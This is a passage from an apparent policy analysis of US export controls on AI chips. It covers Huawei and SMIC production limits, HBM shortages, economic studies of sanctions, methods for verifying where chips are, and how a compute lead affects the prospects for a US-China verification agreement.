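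Progress is faster in other equipment. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition, which carve material from a wafer and add layers to it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because KLA mostly makes inspection equipment, and the leaders in etching and deposition are Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

### SMIC

SMIC's advanced lines have kept growing despite the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of that year, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected Huawei's AI chips to need at most 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC will therefore probably have enough capacity, and the controls mainly affect the quality and cost of its chips.

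Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's plans puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because SMIC will have no EUV machines before then. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC also gets far fewer working chips from each wafer. It cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC.

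Defects have changed what Huawei can design. They fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die (a single piece of silicon) is more likely to contain one than a small die. In an example from Epoch, 70 percent of phone chips of 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect rate, the working share of dies with an area of *A* square millimetres is 0.7 raised to the power *A*/137. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and 18 percent of such dies would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and 35 percent would work.

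Huawei gave up performance to get the better yield. The 950 has about half the computing power of an H100, while the 910C, many of whose dies came from TSMC, has about three quarters. By this measure, Huawei's flagship lost a third of its computing power in one year. The 950 does better in low-precision arithmetic, which suits many AI tasks, but even in 4-bit arithmetic, where it does best, it reaches only about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would be unlikely to have made its main chip smaller if the factory producing it had caught up.

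In September 2026 Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Epoch's projections assume the original schedule. An earlier launch would narrow the gap per chip somewhat, if Huawei can get the memory it needs.

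### High-bandwidth memory

For now, HBM supply limits Huawei's AI chip production more than SMIC's manufacturing does. Before Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks, by Epoch's estimate, mostly from Samsung. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis's count of 11.4 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, before losses in packaging. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

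Its estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM |

The 950PR is Huawei's way around the shortage. It probably uses a form of LPDDR, the memory found in phones, and moves data at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage when a model reads a user's question, because prefill needs more arithmetic and less data movement than writing the answer.

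Chips with Chinese HBM would make up about 120,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026, and even that figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, was reportedly still doing trial runs of HBM3E, a type that South Korean firms have sold since 2024. Huawei sells chips with own-brand HBM but has not named the memory's manufacturer.

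SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. Epoch estimates that Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM alone, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

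### Packaging and software

Packaging, which joins the processor dies and memory into one unit, was the part of the chip-making chain where China was strongest before the controls. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign chip firms for decades. Huawei now wants to make up for SMIC's coarser transistors by stacking one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that the method put 54 percent more transistors into the same area of a 2026 phone chip. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter, and Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

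Epoch finds that China can still import most of the machines for hybrid bonding, which joins two chip layers through dense copper contacts. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the last quarter. US restrictions do cover some of the tools for cutting and filling the vertical channels that Huawei would need to stack three or more layers. The pattern fits the critics' argument fairly well, since Huawei has put its long-term hopes on the part of the supply chain that Washington restricted least.

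Huawei released CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, but according to Epoch it is still years behind. Software should be the critics' best case, because no export control can stop Chinese engineers from improving their own code, and the ban on Nvidia's chips gives them a strong reason to do so. Huawei's new customers also help it find faults, and Chinese AI companies may share more about their designs with Huawei than secretive American ones would with a supplier. Yet when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei also connects its chips in far larger groups than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a system planned for late 2026, but this works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

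### How many chips Huawei makes

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ by a factor of four for 2025 and about two for 2026, partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, about twice the 2025 number, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips.

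| Source | Output in 2025 | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | 200,000 chips | |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | about 300,000 (910C only) | up to 800,000 (all Ascend chips) |
| SemiAnalysis, via Design & Reuse | 805,000 (factory capacity, if memory were available) | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch's 2026 figure matches what the Wall Street Journal reported as Huawei's own expectation, but Huawei's revenue forecast is a reason for some caution. If Huawei earned $12 billion from 1.5 million chips, the average price would be $8,000, well below the roughly $20,000 that Epoch guesses a 950DT costs. The simpler chips may be much cheaper, Huawei may keep many chips for its own cloud business, or it may sell fewer than 1.5 million. The estimate of smuggled memory is weaker still. Epoch based it on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls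 it highly speculative.

Even the high estimate leaves Huawei far behind. Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips equals 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects Nvidia to make in 2026. At the extreme of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share is 6 percent. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI compute, which would put China's total at about 1.1 million H100e. The United States probably added about 30 million in the year, about 27 times China's own production.

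### What economists have found

Economists have studied how Chinese firms respond to export controls, mostly with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares how firms affected by a control changed with how similar, unaffected firms changed over the same years.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, matched the 732 Chinese organisations on BIS's three lists of restricted buyers to a database of supplier relationships. After a Chinese firm was listed, it ended about 70 to 76 percent more relationships with American suppliers than comparable firms did, and formed about 49 to 60 percent more new ones with Chinese suppliers. Its total number of suppliers barely changed. Suppliers outside the United States and China also sold more, as ASML did for years before the Dutch government acted.

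This is good evidence that Chinese firms look for domestic suppliers when Washington cuts them off. It is weaker evidence on whether the replacements were any good, because the data count relationships and don't show what the firms bought or how well it worked. The sample also ends about when the October 2022 rule began, so the paper tests the blacklisting of particular firms, not a ban on a whole country. Marco Macchiavelli, one of its four authors, has argued that controls hurt American firms' profits. A reply in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts this but argues that foreign competitors that keep selling are a greater danger, because they help China reach the frontier and build substitutes sooner.

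Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, looked at an older rule. In 2007 Washington restricted sales to China of civilian goods with military uses. BIS had drawn up a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them, which gave the researchers a natural comparison group. Using customs, company and patent records from 2000 to 2013, they compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

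- The restricted firms' imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by about 55 percent, so other suppliers did not fill the gap.
- Their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent.
- Their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent.
- Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted kinds of goods filed 361 percent more patents on those goods.

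The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because it reflects an increase from about two patents a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. The tax records that show who supplied whom begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same firms had been suppliers in 2007. A company that entered the business because of the rule would therefore count as one that the rule had made more inventive. When the researchers match each firm to a very similar one, the rise in patents remains statistically significant, but the rise in research spending does not.

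The fall in sales matters most for the chip question. The affected firms put more into research to find substitutes, but they sold less for six years and were smaller than comparable firms through at least 2013.

Evidence on the more recent controls is thinner. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a preprint, compares patent applications in fields restricted by American policy with those in other fields. Applications by Americans in China fell by 12 to 40 percent, and no other group of applicants there showed a significant decline. The preprint also reports that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because those that had relied on the American market had less reason to innovate. These findings are evidence against the idea that controls simply make Chinese firms more inventive, though patents are a poor measure of secret or fast-moving work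 such as chip manufacturing.

### Whether China makes more chips than it otherwise would

The evidence indicates that the controls strengthened China's will to make its own chips and led to some of the funding for it, though both were rising anyway. Whether the controls raised output depends on which of them one imagines removing.

If Washington had banned Nvidia's best chips but left equipment and memory alone, Chinese factories would almost certainly be making more AI chips today. As a rough calculation, a standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, and if 35 percent of them work, that is enough for 25 Ascend 950s. With 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, Huawei could make about 6 million chips a year. Epoch assumes that packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, which would leave nearly 5 million, worth about 2.4 million H100e. Epoch estimates that Huawei will actually make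 880,000 in 2026. The 35 percent yield is illustrative and doesn't come from SMIC's records, but at half that yield the total would still be 1.2 million.

Huawei would need about 24 million stacks of HBM a year to make that many chips. That is conceivable, since Chinese firms got 13 million before the 2024 deadline, many of them in the last few months. But Nvidia already takes about half of the world's supply and would probably outbid Chinese firms for some of the HBM.

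If Washington had issued none of the rules since October 2022, SMIC would have had American engineers and spare parts, and Huawei could have bought all the HBM it could afford. But Chinese internet companies would have gone on buying Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei might have had more capacity than customers. The H20 years don't settle whether it would have, because Nvidia was then selling a weakened chip and Huawei was stockpiling for a cut-off it expected. Critics of the controls usually have this comparison in mind, and it's a real possibility that Chinese factories would have made fewer AI chips without the rules. But China would have had far more compute, since the imported chips would have been much better than those they replaced.

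The answer changes again if the comparison starts before Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei would probably have gone on using TSMC, and SMIC might have had its EUV machine. There would have been many more Chinese-designed AI chips, but perhaps not many made in China. As late as 2025, much of what people now call China's domestic output was still designed in China but made elsewhere. Huawei's best chip that year combined dies from TSMC with memory from South Korea.

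Investment takes years to produce chips, so the critics may yet be right. In Epoch's most generous case, China processes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030, 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

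## Whether the controls make Chinese compute harder to count

When Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba, it has a record of the sale and knows the serial number. A smuggled chip travels on false paperwork, and only Chinese companies and officials can see the paperwork for a chip that SMIC makes for Huawei. Critics say the controls have pushed Chinese companies to replace chips that Washington could count with ones it can't.

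Inspectors have five main ways to count AI chips, and each works better on some chips than on others:

| Method | Nvidia chips sold legally | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad | Chinese-made chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | good count, no location | trail ends at the last honest seller | good count, but no record of the user | no record outside China |
| Registry of chips and sites, with spot checks | works, but needs Beijing's consent inside China | shows how many are missing, but not where they are | works, and could list the customers | needs Huawei's records |
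| Location checks built into chips | work while the chip is online | flag chips that fall silent | confirm the site, but not the user | need Huawei to build them in |
| Monitoring of chip factories | counts output, mostly at TSMC | gives a ceiling for the total | counts output, mostly at TSMC | best method, if Beijing admits inspectors |
| Satellite and power evidence | finds large sites | finds large sites | finds large sites, often with the host's help | finds large sites |

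### Sales records and a registry

Existing sales records show how many chips were sold but not where they are, and they become less reliable with each resale. Nvidia sells partly through server makers, distributors and a wide network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that neither Nvidia nor the server makers are liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it plans to divert the chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" of knowing where chips end up after the first export.

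Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after the US government began investigating it. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. Megaspeed then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg research reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Bloomberg also found that the sales Nvidia disclosed to the government were about 50,000 chips short, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). This may be partly because other companies also sold Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* names one of them, the subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese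 firm.

Dhar also reports that many of Nvidia's H200 licence applications listed companies that might install the servers in Chinese data centres. New York Times reporters visited the offices of two of these companies and found them empty.

A registry would be more useful than sales records alone. BIS would keep a central list of each chip's serial number, owner and site, and owners would report every transfer. BIS's current records come from licence applications and export filings, so they show how many chips a buyer has received over time but not how many are in a given building today.

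Officials could then test the registry by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. This would disrupt data centres very little, because they already replace faulty chips (about 0.45 percent a year in one American fleet of 1,056). If a fifth of a buyer's chips had gone to China, 20 random requests would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the buyer owned a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

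The registry would show that chips were missing but not where they had gone. Inspectors would also have to detect forgeries. American prosecutors allege that the men in the Supermicro case showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers while the real ones were already in China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs, and ideally make the chip confirm its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

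### Location checks built into chips

That key also makes it possible to check a chip's location from a distance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a scheme of this kind in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, together with a central registry. It works in three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs its reply with its own key, so that another machine can't reply in its place.
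3. The landmark measures the time the round trip took, which limits how far away the chip can be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore over fibre.

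Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a rough prototype for the H100. They cite estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million to write and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that this method, backed by physical inspections, is the most robust and feasible option. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

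CSET also thinks the method's weaknesses have received too little attention. A chip can reply only after somebody has installed it and connected it to a network, so the landmark can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggler could keep the chip off the internet, in which case the only evidence is that it doesn't reply, and many chips that weren't smuggled won't reply at any given time either. Smugglers can add delay to make a chip's position less certain. They can also use a fast private line to make a distant chip look closer, because regulators have to allow for slow ordinary networks. An adversary who takes over a landmark can fake the measurement.

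The location of a rented chip reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. To find out which, inspectors need the data centre's customer records.

Some smuggled chips can still be found because operators often leave their monitoring software open to outsiders. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava spotted 32 Nvidia B300s this way inside the network of state-owned China Telecom, but it could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A secret state project would presumably be more careful about leaving such software exposed.

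### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia argued for much of 2025 that chip location checks could not work. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that the company had said the checks would need entirely new technology and would still be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker. In March 2026 its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the idea "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill on location checks, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

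By then Nvidia had a product, Fleet Intelligence, that did much of what the bill's sponsors wanted. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 so customers could monitor their own chips. Customers install a small program that sends data from their servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report based on The Register, says the data include power use, temperature and network delay, all signed with the chip's built-in certificate. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* adds that the tool uses no satellite positioning and cannot switch a chip off.

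On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia says that tens of millions are in service in approved countries, so the tool probably covered less than 1 percent of them in late 2026. Even if every neocloud complies, the requirement leaves out other kinds of buyer, and a smuggler who acts as a reseller won't install the tool.

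The Chip Security Act would go further. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed allowed the act into the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law at that point.

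The bill leaves a good deal to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gave Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent abroad. Location checks inside the chip would count, but so would "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that periodic audits could be announced in advance, which would let an owner move things around before the auditors arrive. This seems right, given the dummy servers. Whichever mechanism Commerce chooses, officials would learn where a chip is but couldn't disable it, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026) notes. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm a licence before they could connect.

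### China's complaint about back doors

In the summer of 2025, a few months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, China's Cyberspace Administration labelled some American AI chips a security risk and demanded answers about back doors, according to Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and its chief security officer wrote that August that putting back doors and kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers".

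The complaint overstates what Fleet Intelligence does. But Beijing can't easily check what an American company's software does inside a chip, and a stream of data on power use and configuration from Chinese data centres would interest any intelligence service. Foster's licensing idea would also let Washington stop a chip from working by withholding its licence, which is close to what the Chinese regulator said it feared.

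Location checks could therefore make the counting problem worse. If Chinese buyers distrust chips that report their position, they have another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips send no data abroad. Nobody has measured this effect, and Beijing had many other reasons to steer companies away from Nvidia.

### Watching factories and looking for buildings

The best place to count Chinese-made chips is the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that any factory able to make frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to hide. In China, SMIC makes nearly all the advanced logic chips, and only a few companies could supply the memory and do the packaging. Inspectors at those sites could put every new chip on a registry, and would then only have to search for chips made before the agreement.

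Outside estimates of chip output are poor because they depend on the share of dies that work, which SMIC keeps secret. Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives a second check, but not for Huawei's 950PR, which uses none. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

The controls have reduced access to Chinese factories, since American engineers left them after the 2022 rule. The Match Act, part of the same defence package, would restrict foreign toolmakers further. According to Eastland, an earlier draft would have stopped companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would require them to ask Washington first. That small change might keep a few foreign engineers inside the factories.

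Satellite imagery is the only method in the table that needs nobody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that it can reliably identify data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, because a building of that size with large cooling towers looks unusual. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container. The threshold rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. Power records are also poor at revealing small data centres, since even a 10-megawatt load looks much like that of a bitcoin mine or a small industrial plant, and inspectors would need to get the records from Chinese utilities.

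Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if China tried to hide its data centres. Developers could also split a big project across many small sites. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025 would fill 66 sites of 10,000, or 660 sites of 1,000, which would be too small to notice by satellite. Training one model across hundreds of sites is hard, though it is getting easier as developers learn to train with less data passing between sites. Huawei's weaker chips need more electricity for the same work, so a secret site that used them would be bigger and easier to spot than one that used smuggled Blackwells.

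Paper records can trace more chips than satellite images can. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but has placed only 15 percent in specific large data centres. They think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

### Two effects on the hidden share

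The argument that the controls enlarge the hidden share of Chinese compute starts with smuggling, which exists because companies can't buy the banned chips openly. The controls have also moved orders to Huawei and given Chinese companies, including those building ordinary products, a reason to conceal what they own. As a result, an inspector can't easily tell a company that hides chips only to avoid American prosecution from one working on a secret state project.

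Defenders of the controls can answer that sales records never showed where chips ended up. If Nvidia had kept selling freely, Washington would know how many chips had entered China but not what Beijing did with them, and a secret project could have drawn on a much larger legal supply. The controls also gave American officials a reason to learn how to track chips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that officials have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. The location tools, the registry proposals and the November rule on rented chips all came out of attempts to enforce the controls, and inspectors could use most of them under an agreement. However, these methods apply to American chips, not to those made in the Chinese factories that matter most for the future.

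### The break-even rule

Under the formula for the time inspectors have, *T* = *m* × (*k*/*d*)^*a*, a larger hidden share *d* reduces the time gained from the controls. Suppose the margin *m* is six months, *a* = 0.5, and the controls raise the compute lead *k* from 1 to 10. If the hidden share stays at a tenth, inspectors' time rises from 19 months to 60. If it rises to a half, they have only 27 months. If they can count nothing (*d* = 1), they have 19 months, the same as without the controls.

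So the controls increase tolerance for hidden gains only if the lead grows by a larger factor than the hidden share does. This holds for any margin and any positive *a*, which affect only how many months are gained or lost.

The rule is easier to apply in terms of chips, because *k*/*d* is the leader's compute divided by the rival's hidden compute. Export controls don't give the United States more chips, so in this formula they help only if they cut the number of chips China can hide. In the examples, China's hidden stock fell from 10 units per 100 American units to 5 when *d* was a half, but stayed at 10 when *d* was 1.

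What *d* actually is depends on what inspectors can see, and the estimates are rough. At the end of 2025 China could use about 2.7 million H100e:

- If only the smuggled chips are hidden, *d* is about a quarter. Epoch's range for smuggling gives anything from 12 to 44 percent.
- If every chip inside China is hidden, whether smuggled, Chinese-made or legally bought, *d* is about 65 percent. Only rented chips remain in view.
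- If Beijing opened its factories and data centres to inspectors, *d* might fall to a tenth or less, but nobody has tried this.

The first figure depends on how much smuggling outsiders miss. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 percent is hidden. If the 282,000 H100e in public allegations are half of all smuggling, the total is 564,000 and *d* is 22 percent. If they are a tenth, the total is 2.8 million and *d* is almost 60 percent. Nvidia describes a much smaller problem, telling Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than 0.5 percent of its controlled products, but court cases cover only the smuggling that someone has caught.

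Whether the controls have passed the break-even point depends on how many chips China would hide without them. Smuggled chips equaled about 4 percent of American compute at the end of 2025 (range 2 to 11 percent), and all the chips in China equaled about 12 percent. Suppose that without controls China had half as much compute as the United States and hid a tenth of it. Its hidden stock would then be 5 percent of the American one, close to the middle estimate for smuggling. If China had matched the United States, the figure would be 10 percent, and with a third as much compute it would be about 3 percent. Both the tenth and the size of China's stock without controls are guesses. On these numbers, the controls may have gained or lost inspectors some time, and the uncertainty about smuggling alone is enough to change the answer.

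The balance can also shift from year to year. An inspector who treated every chip in China as hidden would have estimated the US lead at about 18 months at the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the estimate would rise to about 22 months by the end of 2026, because American companies added chips faster than Huawei and the smugglers did.

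## Whether a lead makes an agreement more or less likely

The time inspectors would have to find hidden chips matters only if the United States and China agree on limits that inspectors could check, and by December 2026 they had not agreed on any limits to AI development. A large lead could make an agreement more likely, because the leader can tolerate imperfect monitoring and has something to offer. It could also make one less likely by convincing the leader that it doesn't need an agreement.

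### The lead as leverage

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued in a 2026 report on automated AI research (using AI systems to develop better ones) that a longer lead over China would give Washington time and a stronger position in negotiations. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" such research. IFP doesn't want a slowdown now, but it wants the government to be ready for one, partly by extending the lead. American companies could then move some of their compute from automated research to safety work without falling behind.

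IFP estimates that a tenfold compute advantage now gives the United States a capability lead of about eight months. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise the compute advantage above a hundredfold and add "several months" to the lead, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven more. In IFP's best case, the lead might exceed two years. The current lead and the gain from stopping distillation total 15 months, so the tighter controls would have to supply most of the remaining nine. If these figures are right, a tenfold increase in the compute advantage would lengthen the lead about as much as stopping distillation.

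IFP also expects the lead to fade, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold a year. Dangerous abilities would then reach China anyway, which is a reason for the United States to negotiate while it is still ahead. IFP recommends that American officials use their new AI dialogue with China to draft common guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification technologies each side would use. It also wants intelligence agencies to get better at finding foreign data centres without permission, since a deal might come before the verification technology is ready.

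IFP doesn't explain what Washington would offer Beijing in exchange for an agreement. Export controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to loosen them in return for limits on AI. But IFP also wants Congress to write the restrictions on the best chips into law, and a president couldn't easily offer to loosen them if that required an act of Congress.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubts that the controls are worth much in a negotiation. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get around them, that developers make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and that a country can gain a lot from spreading ordinary models through its economy. The paper proposes adding measures that the United States and its allies would enforce together, such as thresholds on training compute and checks on who uses the best models through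 the cloud.

The leaks have reduced the compute lead without removing it, and Beijing evidently still wants the chips. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that loosening the controls was one of Xi Jinping's top requests at his September 2026 summit with Trump. Chatham House is more convincing when it criticizes Washington's inconsistency. It worries mainly that allies can't plan, but the policy reversals also weaken Washington's bargaining position with Beijing. Chinese officials saw the Trump administration restrict the H20 in April 2025 and allow it again that summer, so they might reasonably wait for the next reversal instead of making concessions to get one.

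### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Even if both governments wanted limits, each would have to let the other check its compliance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that deals are rare because inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The paper uses this to explain why rivals don't make more deals that would preserve the balance of power and save them the expense of an arms race. Fear of cheating can't fully explain it, because a government can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

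For a deal to work, the chance of catching a cheater must be high enough to deter cheating, and inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or race than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both requirements, the two sides won't agree.

In a slightly simplified form that ignores the discounting of future gains, the first requirement is

[*q* + *t* × (1 − *q*)] × *S* ≥ *q* × *G* − *c*

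- *q* is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- *t* is the chance that monitors catch a round that has not succeeded.
- *S* is what the two sides together gain from having a deal.
- *G* is what the cheater gains from success, compared with life after the deal collapses.
- *c* is the cost of one round.

With invented values of 0.1 for *q*, 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 1 for *c*, monitors need to catch at least 11 percent of unsuccessful rounds. That minimum rises to 44 percent if *G* doubles to 60, or to 33 percent if *S* instead falls to 5. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection always works if inspectors learn nothing except whether the other side is cheating.

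Their historical cases show how much depends on what inspectors would see:

- Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it.
- They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Inspections would have been necessary, and Britain refused them partly because they would have shown how weak it was. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard".
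- Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces in the 1990s because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what inspectors learned. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.
- American negotiators on the 1987 missile treaty first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for intrusive but more limited inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

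AI falls somewhere between battleships and aircraft. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that a large training cluster is easy to see but may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals only whether the inspected side complied, as the missile sensor did, and that lets that side check what information left the building. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

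Daley also describes how the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, so the other side remains uncertain, and opponents of the agreement there use the uncertainty to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check.

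### What a wide lead does to each side's demands

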